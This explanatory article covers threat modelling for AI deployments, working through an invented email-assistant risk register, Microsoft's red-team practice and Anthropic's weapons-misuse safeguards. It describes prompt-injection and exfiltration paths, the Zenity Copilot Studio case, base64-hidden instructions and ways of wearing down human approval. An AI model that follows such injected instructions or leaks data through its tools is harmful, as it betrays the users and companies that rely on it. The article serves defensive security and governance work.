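# How threat models guide red teaming, guardrails and risk sign-off in AI deployments

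## What a threat model is and the three things it should supply

A threat model is a written account of what a system must protect, who or what could cause harm, by which paths, and what the people responsible do about each. The method comes from software security. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, described it for Microsoft's product teams and distinguished three terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A threat is any event, malicious or not, that could harm the system. A vulnerability is the weakness that lets it happen, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit that weakness. For example, a stranger reading the payroll file is a threat, the missing password check is the vulnerability, and typing in the file's address is the attack.

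Companies now draw up threat models for products built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Many of these products are agents, AI systems that use tools to take actions, often over many steps without human approval. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine gives two reasons why the older methods fit these products badly. First, the same input can produce a different output on each run, so a defence that worked once may not work again. Second, the commands a model should follow arrive in the same natural language as the material it should only process. Programmers prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form, by writing queries that keep commands and data apart. According to the article, a similar fix is unlikely for language models, and defenders can offer only statistical assurance, with wide uncertainty.

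A threat model is worth writing when people other than its authors use it, and in an AI deployment three groups should. A red team, the people or programs authorized to attack a system to find its failures before others do, needs a ranked list of targets. Engineers who build guardrails need a statement of what each one defends against. Guardrails are controls, such as classifiers, permission rules and approval steps, that limit what an AI system takes in, says or does while running. The executives, risk committees and auditors who answer for the system need an account of which risks are closed and which are accepted. A risk is closed when a control for it is in place and has passed a stated test. An accepted risk is one that a named person with authority has decided to carry, with reasons and a review date.

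Standard descriptions of threat modelling cover some of these outputs. Tufts University teaches that a typical effort produces a prioritised list of security improvements as well as the model itself. The account for governance comes instead from corporate risk management, and a team of engineers working alone is most likely to leave out this output.

### The four questions

Most practitioners organise the work around four questions that the security engineer Adam Shostack developed between 2006 and 2014. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, puts the questions in a fixed order. A team first asks "What are we working on?" and then "What can go wrong?" It next decides how to respond to each problem it found, and finally considers whether it did the job well enough.

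Shostack (2024) explains in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that the wording is deliberate. "Working on" keeps a team focused on the part of the system it is still changing, where fixes are easy, whereas with "building" the team would be more likely to reopen everything already finished. A whiteboard sketch is enough to answer the question, though many teams draw a data flow diagram, which shows where information enters, moves and leaves. The most useful marks on the diagram are the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system. For example, an email from a stranger crosses a trust boundary when it enters a program that holds an employee's password.

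Shostack wanted the question "What can go wrong?" to use plain words so that executives and engineers could both answer it without first arguing over what counts as a threat. For language models, the answer nearly always includes prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type the text directly. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides it in a web page or document that the model will read later. A jailbreak is a related attack, usually by the user, that defeats a model's safeguards so that it answers requests it should refuse. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works reliably across many harmful requests.

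The question "What are we going to do about it?" has four possible answers: mitigate the risk with a control, eliminate it by removing the feature, transfer it to someone else, or accept it. Shostack avoided the wording "How are we going to fix it?" because fixing is only one of the four. A team that decides against a feature and writes down why has also done threat modelling.

He differs slightly from his co-authors on the last question, which he words as "Did we do a good job?" He grants that the Manifesto's "good enough" suits organisations that are just starting, but says it is hard to know what good enough might be. For an AI system, a partial answer is to set a pass mark before testing. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Question 4*, a guide from a research centre at the American non-profit MITRE, lists a security assessment as one way to answer the question. In that assessment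 an internal or external team probes the system, which is effectively red teaming.

Shostack also says that threat modelling may be over once a team has found its problems and added them to its list of pending work, and that counting the repairs as part of the exercise makes it look slow and expensive. This is sensible for ordinary software, where a repaired bug usually stays repaired. But a guardrail around a language model lowers the failure rate without bringing it to zero, so someone has to measure the new rate and decide whether to accept it. A threat model that stops at the list of pending work has no place to record that decision. A threat register provides one by setting out the threat model as a table, with one row per threat giving its rank, control, test, owner and status.

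### What STRIDE, ATLAS, the AI Exchange and MAESTRO add

STRIDE, the scheme in the 1999 Microsoft paper, helps teams answer these questions with a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Microsoft pairs each threat with the property it violates. Tampering violates integrity, for example, and information disclosure violates confidentiality. A team considers which of the six could happen at each point in its diagram. Kohnfelder and Garg also described an early version of accepted risk. They thought it reasonable in many cases to leave denial-of-service threats unaddressed, if the team identified every one and explained why.

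STRIDE predates today's language models and lists no attacks on them. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of such attacks, which its maintainers compile from real incidents and from demonstrations by red teams and researchers. The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, which are an attacker's intermediate aims, such as initial access or exfiltration (getting data out). Each tactic includes techniques for achieving it, with a maturity label of feasible, demonstrated or realized. These labels help anyone who has to quantify likelihood. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single project and a switch to monthly releases. If nobody has revised an agent's threat model for a year, it probably omits some of the new techniques.

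OWASP is a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, and its OWASP AI Exchange links threats to the controls that address them. A team can also use it to rule out threats that do not apply, based on who trained the model, who runs it and whether text from outsiders reaches the prompt. Whether a threat applies also depends on whether anyone would gain from the attack. For example, a spammer gains by fooling a spam filter, but a patient rarely gains by fooling a program that diagnoses skin disease from a photograph.

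The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, which deals with agents, divides a system into seven layers: the foundation model, data operations, the agent framework that gives the model its tools, deployment infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of people, services and other agents. The analyst looks for threats in each layer and then for chains that cross several. One such chain is the "confused deputy", in which an agent with wide permissions does something for a user that the user could not do alone. MAESTRO's ten phases extend to the risk that remains after the controls are in place, so Infosecurity Magazine's article classifies it too narrowly by placing it under the first question and ATLAS under the second.

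That remainder is called residual risk, and the OWASP AI Exchange gives a sequence of steps for reaching it. The team identifies the risks that apply, then estimates the likelihood and impact of each, often on a coloured grid called a heat map. It decides whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each risk. It records the risks in a register, with their severity, treatment plan, owner and status, and keeps the people affected informed. It then settles who is responsible for each threat, since a supplier may run the model while the company runs the application around it, and checks that outside parties do their share. Next, it selects controls, starting with the highest risks and the cheapest controls, and accepts the residual risk. The team continues to manage the controls and reassess the risks for as long as the system runs.

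Acceptance appears twice in that sequence. Early on, it is an alternative to a control, and the organisation does nothing because the risk is small or treating it would cost more than the harm. At the end, it applies to every threat, including those with good controls. The Exchange covers this later acceptance in one sentence, which does not specify who accepts the risk, on what evidence or for how long.

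### A constructed example: the email assistant

The following example and all its figures are invented. A company's staff use an AI assistant that handles 50,000 emails a day across the company. It can search and read an employee's mailbox, write summaries, and send or forward messages under the employee's name.

The diagram has three trust boundaries that matter. Mail from outside enters the model's input alongside the employee's request. The model's output goes to the function that sends mail. The search function accesses mailboxes, possibly with wider rights than the employee who made the request.

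The team scores each threat's impact from 1 (a nuisance) to 5 (serious damage to the company). It scores likelihood as 1 (not expected at all), 2 (about once a year), 3 (about once a month), 4 (about once a week) or 5 (daily). It then ranks the threats by the product of the two scores, a common method that some practitioners dispute.

| Rank | Threat | Impact × likelihood | Control | Test | Owner | Status |
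|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary gives the wrong time for a meeting | 3 × 4 = 12 | Summary quotes the line that contains the time | Staff check 1,000 summaries against the original emails | Head of operations | Open |
| 2 | A hidden instruction in an incoming email makes the assistant forward confidential mail | 5 × 2 = 10 | Approval rule for outside addresses | Red team makes 300 attempts | Finance director | Open |
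| 3 | The assistant shows an employee mail from a mailbox that she may not open | 4 × 2 = 8 | Search runs with the employee's own permissions | Automated access test on every mailbox | Head of IT | Closed |
| 4 | A flood of very long emails stops the assistant for a morning | 2 × 3 = 6 | None; staff read their own mail meanwhile | None | Head of IT | Accepted |
| 5 | Nobody can tell whether an employee or the assistant sent a message | 2 × 2 = 4 | Log marks every message that the assistant sends | Auditor traces 100 messages | Head of compliance | Closed |

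Most of these rows fit easily into STRIDE. The third is elevation of privilege through a confused deputy, the fourth is denial of service, and the fifth is repudiation, for which Microsoft's example is a person who says "I didn't send that email". The top row is harder to place because it has no attacker. The AI Exchange deliberately covers only manipulation by attackers, not general inaccuracy, so a team that worked from it alone could miss the highest-scoring threat on the list. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE framework for securing AI systems, note that accidental threats can have similar consequences to hostile ones and belong in the same defence. A threat may also be "malicious or otherwise" under the 1999 definition.

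The mail-forwarding row comes second. It is the better one to follow, because it needs all three outputs.

### From the register to a red-team target

"Test for prompt injection" would be a poor instruction to a red team because it doesn't specify who the attacker is or what counts as success. The register supplies both. The attacker can email any employee but has no account inside the company, and wants to send the contents of a confidential message to an address they control. The red team plants a unique phrase in confidential test messages, and an attempt succeeds only if the phrase arrives in an outside inbox. If the model follows the hidden instruction but a later control stops the message, the attempt counts as a near miss, which engineers will still want to know about.

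ATLAS has an entry for this path. MITRE D3FEND's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes how an attacker can use any agent tool that can write something, putting the stolen data in the tool's input as part of an action that looks legitimate. The action could be, for example, sending an email, editing a document or updating a customer record. If the company's assistant can also create calendar invitations, the red team should try to smuggle the phrase out in a meeting description.

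Researchers have already done something similar. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio* reproduces an ATLAS case study in which the security company Zenity attacked a customer-service agent that monitored an email inbox. Zenity had built the agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modelling it on one that the consultancy McKinsey uses, so no real customer lost data. According to PromptRiskDB, the researchers found an agent-managed inbox, used injected prompts to discover the agent's tools and knowledge sources, and then wrote a prompt that retrieved private customer records and sent them out through the agent's email tool. The invented company's red team could follow the same order. The case is also relevant to the likelihood score because it shows that the path works end to end, though the attackers were specialists working on a test system.

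### From the register to a guardrail requirement

The same row gives the engineers their requirement. In this example, the assistant may send mail without approval to colleagues and to outside addresses the employee has written to before. For any other address, the mail server must hold the message until the employee has seen the recipient and attachments and approved it. The system passes if none of 300 attempts succeeds.

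The rule sits in the mail server rather than in the model's instructions so that it applies whatever the model outputs. A sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore hostile instructions is only more text, and a clever email may override it. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language-model applications, said in a statement from OWASP (2026) that developers should assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and should put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

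A requirement in this form also makes clear what the guardrail does not cover, such as wrong meeting times or a message sent to a colleague who should not have it. The row records the rule's purpose, so an engineer who later wants to relax the rule because staff complain about the approval box can look up which threat it addresses and who owns the decision.

One preventive control may not be enough. For threats of high or critical severity, the *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* calls for at least one control to prevent the event and one to detect it, and any threat with only a single control counts as a gap. The company therefore adds an alert for unusual outgoing mail. The alert cannot recall a message already sent, but it can shorten the time an attacker has to repeat the attack.

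### What 300 clean attempts prove

If none of the red team's 300 attempts succeeds, the guardrail has met its pass mark, but it would be wrong to report that the attack no longer works. A short calculation shows what the team can conclude from the result.

Let *p* be the probability that one hostile email succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

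(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the 95% upper bound on the success rate after *n* attempts without a success is about 3/*n*. For 300 attempts, that is 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, all 300 attempts would fail less than one time in twenty.

Even a 1 per cent success rate can matter at this volume of mail. If one email in 10,000 is hostile, the 50,000 daily emails include 5 hostile ones, or 1,825 a year. One per cent of those is about 18, so the test result is compatible with up to that many successful thefts of confidential mail a year. The true figure may be far lower, even zero, but 300 attempts are too few to establish that.

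This result does not support the register's likelihood score of 2, which means about once a year. The bound of eighteen thefts a year is more than one a month, which scores at least 3 on the same scale. That would raise the threat's total score to 5 × 3 = 15 and move it above the wrong meeting time to first place. To support the original score, the red team would need a bound of one success in 1,825 hostile emails, which by the 3/*n* rule takes about 5,475 attempts without a success. An automated red team might manage that many. One success in the original 300 attempts would have raised the bound to about 1.6%, or some 29 thefts a year.

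The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* states that a guardrail that works 99% of the time is not adequate for critical threats, and recommends several overlapping controls. A test of 300 attempts with no failures supports a claim of 99% effectiveness at most.

### Why the bound stops at the attacks tested

This arithmetic rests on the assumption that the hostile emails that arrive next year will resemble the ones the red team sent. Statisticians make the same assumption when they test 300 light bulbs from a factory and draw conclusions about the rest. It is less safe for emails, because attackers can choose them with the defence in mind.

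Suppose all 300 attempts came from fresh addresses that no employee had ever written to. The approval rule is strongest there, because every such address triggers it. Now suppose an attacker breaks into the email account of one of the company's suppliers and sends the hidden instruction from there, asking for the confidential mail in reply. The employee has written to that address many times, so the server sends the reply without approval. This attack could succeed 1% or 90% of the time. The clean run gives no information about that rate, because it included no attempts of this kind, and another 5,000 attempts from fresh addresses would not help.

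The attempts also need variety, because 300 rewordings of one trick are closer to a single attempt than to 300 independent ones, and the bound is then too optimistic even for that kind of attack. The result also becomes less reliable over time, since a new version of the model or a new tool, such as access to shared documents, changes the system under test. After Microsoft fixed the flaw that Zenity exploited in Copilot Studio, the researchers' prompts stopped working, so a retest with those prompts would have found no problem. But according to the ATLAS account of the case, as PromptRiskDB reproduces it, "other prompts may still be effective".

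A red team can widen the range of its attacks, and a good one will add the hacked supplier as soon as someone thinks of it, but it cannot sample from attacks that nobody has thought of. Some risk therefore remains after any test. The measured part is up to 1% for attacks like those tried, and the risk from all other attacks is unmeasured.

### The governance entry

Somebody has to decide what to do about the remaining risk. Kressel and colleagues describe residual risk as the risk that organisations must accept, transfer, ignore or manage by other means, such as insurance. If nobody decides, the company ignores the risk by default and still carries it while the assistant stays switched on.

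Neither the red team nor the engineers who built the guardrail should make the decision. They can say how often the attack worked, but whether the hours the assistant saves justify 18 possible leaks a year depends on what is in the mail, how much harm a leak would do and how much risk the company is willing to take. The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* assigns every accepted or deferred risk to a named owner, preferably a business person rather than someone purely technical. The owner's record contains the level of the remaining risk, the business reason for accepting it, any compensating controls, a review schedule and the events that would reopen the question. Critical risks are reviewed monthly, high risks quarterly, and any risk immediately if the threats change. Some laws, including some for medical devices, also require written records of remaining risk.

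For the email assistant, the entry might read as follows. Forwarding to unfamiliar outside addresses is closed, and none of 300 attempts succeeded. Up to 1% of hostile emails of the kind tested could still succeed, causing up to about 18 leaks a year. The risk from hacked accounts of regular correspondents is unknown. The finance director accepts these risks for three months because the assistant saves the sales staff an hour a day and the alert on outgoing mail limits the damage. She will review the decision sooner if the supplier changes the model, the assistant gains a new tool, or any confidential message leaves the company. The red team will test emails from known correspondents before the review.

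"Closed" here describes the result of a test, and a closed risk can still produce a leak. The finance director can also refuse to accept the risk. She could have the rule extended to every outside address, which would add many more approval boxes, or stop the assistant from sending mail outside the company, which would remove the path but also much of the product's value. Either choice would be easier to defend than signing an acceptance without seeing the figure of 18.

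A company that buys its assistant from a supplier usually cannot inspect the code. Under the MAESTRO process, an unverified control counts as "Planned", not "Implemented", unless the supplier provides an attestation or an outside auditor has reported on it. An attestation is a statement, signed by an accountable person or auditor, that specific controls exist and specific risks are closed or accepted. Its value depends on traceability, which means being able to follow a threat from the register to its control, its test result and the decision on the remaining risk. In the example, a reader can do that for the mail-forwarding threat in a few minutes. If the supplier attested only that the assistant "has protections against prompt injection", the finance director could not tell which attacks anyone had tried, how many times, or what risk was left for her to accept.

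## How Microsoft's red team decides what to attack

The email assistant's register had five threats, few enough for one red team to test them all. A company with hundreds of AI products has far more threats than its testers can cover, so it has to choose which ones to test. Microsoft has publicly described how its AI red team, formed in 2018, chooses. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account.

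By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. According to SC Media, 45% of the products were applications and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's word for its AI assistants. So about three-quarters were products built around a model. The team's lessons are practitioners' judgement, because it did not test the same products with another method to see which found more.

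### How the team describes an attack

The team describes every finding with the same five categories, which it calls its ontology. One of the paper's case studies, on an AI application that processes videos, shows how the categories relate to each other.

| Category | What the team records | The video application |
|---|---|---|
| System | The whole model or application under test | An AI application that processes videos from users |
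| Actor | The person whom the red team plays | A hostile user |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the method at each stage and the steps to repeat it | Scan the application's services, upload a malicious video file, watch the replies for details of internal resources |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | An outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video |
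| Impact | The harm that follows | The attacker gains rights inside the system that he should not have |

The old version of FFmpeg was vulnerable to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker who cannot reach a company's internal network gets one of its servers to send requests there. Here, the malicious file pointed FFmpeg to internal addresses, and FFmpeg fetched the data there.

This attack did not require a language model to misbehave. An AI red team that tested only for prompt injection and jailbreaks would have missed it, and a threat model that listed only attacks on models would have left it out. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that AI products still have the old security risks, along with new ones.

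Microsoft's red team uses "weakness" for what Kohnfelder and Garg called a vulnerability in 1999, and "tactics, techniques and procedures" for what they called an attack. The team's main addition is the actor, who need not be hostile.

### Working back from the harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with impact, although it comes last in the table. The team first works out what harm the product could do in the real world, then looks for ways that harm could happen. A tester who starts with a favourite attack may well get it to work without finding anything that needs fixing.

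Knowing what the system can do and where people use it helps the red team identify possible impacts. The same language model could help a novelist with a plot or summarise patient records for a hospital, and the same error would matter far more in the hospital.

This method would have improved the invented company's register. The harm there was confidential mail reaching an outsider, and the team considered only one path, in which the assistant forwards the mail. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe another, in which a scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction that makes the assistant put a malicious link in its summary. When the employee clicks the link, it takes data out or installs malware. The company's approval rule would never apply, because the assistant sends no mail. The team would probably miss this attack if it started from the row about forwarding, but would have a fair chance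 of thinking of it by working back from the harm.

The team also skips attacks that only work on more capable models. For example, an attacker can disguise an instruction in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. A large model may decode the instruction and follow it, but a small one can't decode it. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the small model "capability constrained" and consider testing it for such attacks a waste of resources. A small model may also contain too little information about chemistry or hacking to need a test for dangerous knowledge.

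This saves time, but the exemption applies only to the current model. When the red team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak. Replacing a small model with a larger one therefore brings back threats that the red team had good reason to skip. The register should keep those rows, with the reason for skipping them and a note to test them when the model changes.

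### Why testers also play ordinary users

In some operations, the red team tests what happens when people use a product as intended, without an attacker. For one case study, testers played people in emotional distress to see how a chatbot would respond. For another, they asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving either person's gender, and looked at which gender the model gave each role.

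Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the same harmful content is probably worse when it reaches an innocent user than a hostile one. The hostile user has gone to some trouble to get it, while the innocent user did not ask for it and may not recognise it as a failure. The researchers add that most safety research assumes a hostile user.

Microsoft's February 2026 guidance on threat modelling for AI describes three common kinds of accidental misuse. People overestimate how capable a system is, use it for purposes its designers never intended, or accept wrong answers because the design makes errors hard to spot. The email assistant's wrong meeting time is an example of the third kind, because an employee who reads only "Tuesday at 3" has no reason to doubt it.

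These tests are easy to cut when a deadline approaches. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming practice, found that organisations often overlook or deprioritise user research, and that industry red teams work within tighter operational constraints than academic ones.

### Should likelihood affect the ranking?

The email register ranks threats by impact multiplied by likelihood. In its February guidance, Microsoft rejects that method for products with very many users. A failure that occurs once in a million interactions would happen 3,000 times a day in a product with three billion daily interactions. Even the email assistant, with 50,000 emails a day, would produce it about 18 times a year. Microsoft warns that multiplying a high impact by a low likelihood creates "false comfort" and pressure to dismiss severe risks.

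Its alternative is to prioritize threats by impact and use likelihood to choose the response. A severe threat gets attention however rare it is. People can review rare failures one by one, but frequent ones need automatic controls.

The two methods put the email assistant's top two threats in opposite orders.

| Threat | Impact | Likelihood | Order by multiplying | Order by impact | Response that suits its frequency |
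|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A summary gives the wrong meeting time | 3 | 4 | First (12) | Second | Automatic: every summary quotes the line with the time |
| A hidden instruction forwards confidential mail | 5 | 2 | Second (10) | First | Human: the employee approves mail to unfamiliar addresses |

The controls are the same as before, but the red team changes which threat it tests first and which one it leaves out if it has time for only one.

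The one-in-a-million argument is weaker than it looks, however, because it applies only to people who estimate likelihood per interaction and forget to multiply by the number of interactions. In the email register, likelihood is the number of events per year across the whole company, so the score already includes volume. Multiplying a severe impact by 3,000 failures a day would put the threat at the top of the list.

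Microsoft's point about pressure is stronger. Whoever wants to release the product has a reason to argue for a lower likelihood, and a small change is enough to alter the ranking. Changing the estimate for the forwarding threat from "about once a month" to "about once a year" moves it from first to second.

There is also a good case for multiplying impact by likelihood. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the conventional definition of risk, which combines the likelihood that a threat succeeds with the severity of the result. If ten threats score 5 for impact and the red team has time for only four, it needs another way to choose among them, and likelihood is the obvious candidate. Impact scores are guesses too, and if they alone decide how the red team spends its time, managers who want that time have an incentive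 to score all their threats 5.

Microsoft's own red team also considers likelihood. When Microsoft announced the 2025 paper, it wrote that the team focuses on the vulnerabilities "most likely to cause harm in the real world". The team also judges likelihood when it applies the rule about capability, since it drops attacks whose chance of success is close to zero.

Impact should still come first when choosing red-team targets, because a large part of the red team's job is finding out how likely an attack is to succeed. If a low likelihood estimate keeps a threat off the list, nobody tests the threat or corrects the estimate. Once the red team has measured a success rate, multiplying it by impact becomes a sensible way to divide the repair budget. Likelihood can also break ties between threats of equal impact, if the register records where the estimate came from.

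### Does a red team find only what the threat model predicted?

Both methods can rank only the threats already on the list. A critic could therefore object that a red team that follows a threat model will confirm what the model's writer already feared and miss everything else.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions differed along thirteen dimensions. Some testers were told little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others were given a named risk and a list of its subcategories.

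The researchers then ran an experiment using instructions from five real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote the instructions for three kinds of harm: physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy. Each version named the harm at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, these were physical harm in general, loss of life, and instructions for making the poison ricin. An automated attacker wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 resulting sets of instructions and tried them on five models, making 22,500 attempts in all. Another model judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

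A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as a change in the model under attack (1.31). More precise instructions often made the attacker less successful. For harm to autonomy, the success rate fell from 19.2% with the broadest instructions to 15.3% with the most precise, and for physical harm it fell from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harm it rose from 20.7% to 22.7%, with a dip to 16.0% in between.

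Instructions with worked examples had a higher success rate than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), while instructions with explicit definitions of harm had a lower one (15.1% against 18.7%). These two results are less certain because the researchers did not vary examples and definitions separately, so some other difference among the five original sets of instructions could explain them.

When a company uses its register to direct a red team, it needs precise targets to calculate a success rate. The email company's red team has one, which is to get a unique phrase into an outside inbox. But a red team that receives only precise targets may find less, so it would be sensible to give it some broad ones too, along with examples of past attacks if the company has them.

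The experiment tests the objection only indirectly, because it measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many unexpected kinds of harm turned up. The attackers were also programs, whereas a person who notices something odd can abandon the instructions and follow it up. Precision had little overall effect, with success rates of 18.3%, 16.1% and 17.3% for the three levels. Feffer and colleagues' strongest point, that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", hardly needs an experiment to support it.

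Microsoft's red team has since tested its predictions over a longer period. In April 2025, Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) introduced the team's list of ways agents can fail. The team compiled the list from its early operations, threat modelling with other parts of the company, and interviews with practitioners. It then spent twelve months attacking deployed agents. According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), the results confirmed some predictions, disproved others and included failures the team had not anticipated. The updated list adds seven categories.

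The 2025 list correctly predicted, among other things, that human approval would be a weak point. The testers exploited this failure more consistently than any other. They sent reviewers so many requests that the reviewers stopped reading them, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. In several operations, once someone had started the agent, an outside input led to a serious result, such as stolen data, without any further human involvement. This should worry the email company's finance director, whose main control is an approval box.

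Attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen were largely missing from the 2025 list. An attacker can hide instructions for such an agent in text too small for people to read, or place buttons outside the visible part of the window. Another new category is disclosing how a system works. This is mostly an embarrassment when a chatbot reveals its instructions, but an agent can help an attacker plan by revealing the names of its tools and the conditions that trigger an approval request. Testers often got this information by asking for it, and many of their most damaging attacks depended on it.

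The objection is too strong as it stands, because a red team with a threat model did find failures outside it. But the team's testing was only one of four reasons Microsoft gives for the revision. The other three were changes in the products: open-source agent software spread rapidly, agents that operate a screen came into commercial use, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, became common. In 2025, researchers published 99 security flaws in software for that protocol. A threat model from early 2025 could hardly have covered all of this.

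### Looking for threats that nobody listed

One remedy is to give testers time to explore without a set target. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that standard safety tests measure harms people already understand, while new capabilities can bring harms that no test exists for. Their team therefore explores unfamiliar situations and helps define new categories of harm. In one operation, the team examined whether a persuasive language model with a synthetic voice could run scams by itself.

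Programs can do some of this exploring. Srivastava and colleagues describe ASTRAL, a tool that generates new tests and exposes substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed sets of tests. But it works from set criteria for what the tests should cover, so it is better at finding new examples of a known problem than new problems.

Outsiders bring different assumptions, which is partly why companies also run bug bounties. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, through which the company works with universities, independent researchers and regional experts. The regional experts may be the most useful, because what counts as harmful differs between cultures and a team at headquarters can miss harms in languages other than its own.

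A second proposal is to examine more than the product. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in models and neglect the people, processes and other software around them. They want red teaming at seven stages of a system's life: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. At the email company, someone might have asked then why the assistant had to send mail to outsiders, when it would have been easy to act on the answer.

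The criticism only partly fits Microsoft's team. Three-quarters of the products it had tested were more than a bare model, and one of its published findings concerned an old video program. But the team mostly tests what engineers have already built, and by then the decision to build it is hard to reverse. Majumdar and colleagues do not report a trial of their own framework. They acknowledge that it would require a lot of coordination between departments, and that methods from conventional security may not transfer well to AI.

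The remaining proposal assumes that some threats will get past every test. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should treat security failures in these products as a normal part of operation and monitor for them continuously. For each of fourteen threat categories, they list the records a company should keep and the warning signs to look for in them. In one example, an agent searches a mailbox and finds an email that says the search has failed and asks the agent to delete a project folder. A search should return only information, so any command in the results is suspicious.

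The fourteen categories are themselves a threat model, and alarms for known warning signs can miss unfamiliar attacks, just as tests for known attacks can. Some of the measures avoid this problem. For example, the software can calculate how far each request differs from the usual ones and flag the strangest, even if nobody has described the attack beforehand. However, unusual requests are often innocent, and Majumdar and colleagues warn that staff who receive too many false alarms may overlook the real ones. Monitoring also starts only when the product is in use, so the first victim of a new attack may be a customer. Monitoring works best as a way to find new threats to add to the threat register, so that the red team can test for them.

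### From the red team to the product team

Bullwinkel and colleagues note that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, while the product teams have the resources to develop mitigations. Red teamers who do not own the product have less reason to test it leniently, and the engineers who wrote the code are better placed to fix it. But each finding has to pass between groups with different managers and deadlines.

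The handover worked in the video case. The engineers updated FFmpeg to a secure version and ran it in an isolated environment without network access. The isolation is the more valuable repair because it still protects the internal network if someone finds a similar flaw in the new version.

There is no secure version to install for the chatbot and the distressed user, so someone has to decide how often a bad response is acceptable. The ontology has no category for that decision, or for a finding's owner or status. Microsoft describes red teaming as a first step, followed by other work to measure, manage and govern risk. That later work may well cover the decision. Outsiders can see how Microsoft chooses its targets, but neither the paper nor its announcement reports how many findings product teams fixed, how many the red team retested, or how many a manager accepted.

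Majumdar and colleagues consider this stage decisive. They write that red teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless an organisation tracks the problems, ranks them, fixes them and checks that the fixes cause no new ones. Microsoft recommends a break-fix cycle, in which teams go through several rounds of attack, measurement and repair to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

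The red team has since released two tools that could make the handover easier. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes RAMPART as a way to turn red-team findings and real incidents into repeatable tests. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, developers write a test that describes an attack, such as a prompt injection, and RAMPART runs it automatically whenever the code changes. Engineers use Clarity earlier, for a structured review of the design. Microsoft used both tools internally before releasing them.

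At the email company, the red team's hidden instruction could become one of these tests. If an engineer relaxed the approval rule six months later, the test could fail that day, long before the next red-team exercise. A new attack, such as the malicious link in a summary, would need its own test. The company would also have to decide whether a failed test stops the release, and who may overrule it.

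## How Anthropic built its weapons-misuse guardrails from a threat model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more than Microsoft about how it deals with one threat after identifying it. The threat is that a chatbot helps someone build a weapon capable of mass casualties. Anthropic published its account in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures, and the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the company's case that they are enough.

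The requirement comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. ASL-3 applies to a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and the company could not rule out that it had this ability, so it switched on the protections as a precaution.

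### Why universal jailbreaks became the main target

The attacker in this threat model is a person or group with roughly an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Anthropic counts only the harm AI adds beyond what such people could have done with 2023 tools. The policy covers all four kinds of weapon, but at launch the new classifiers covered only biological weapons. The company was still considering whether to extend them to the other three.

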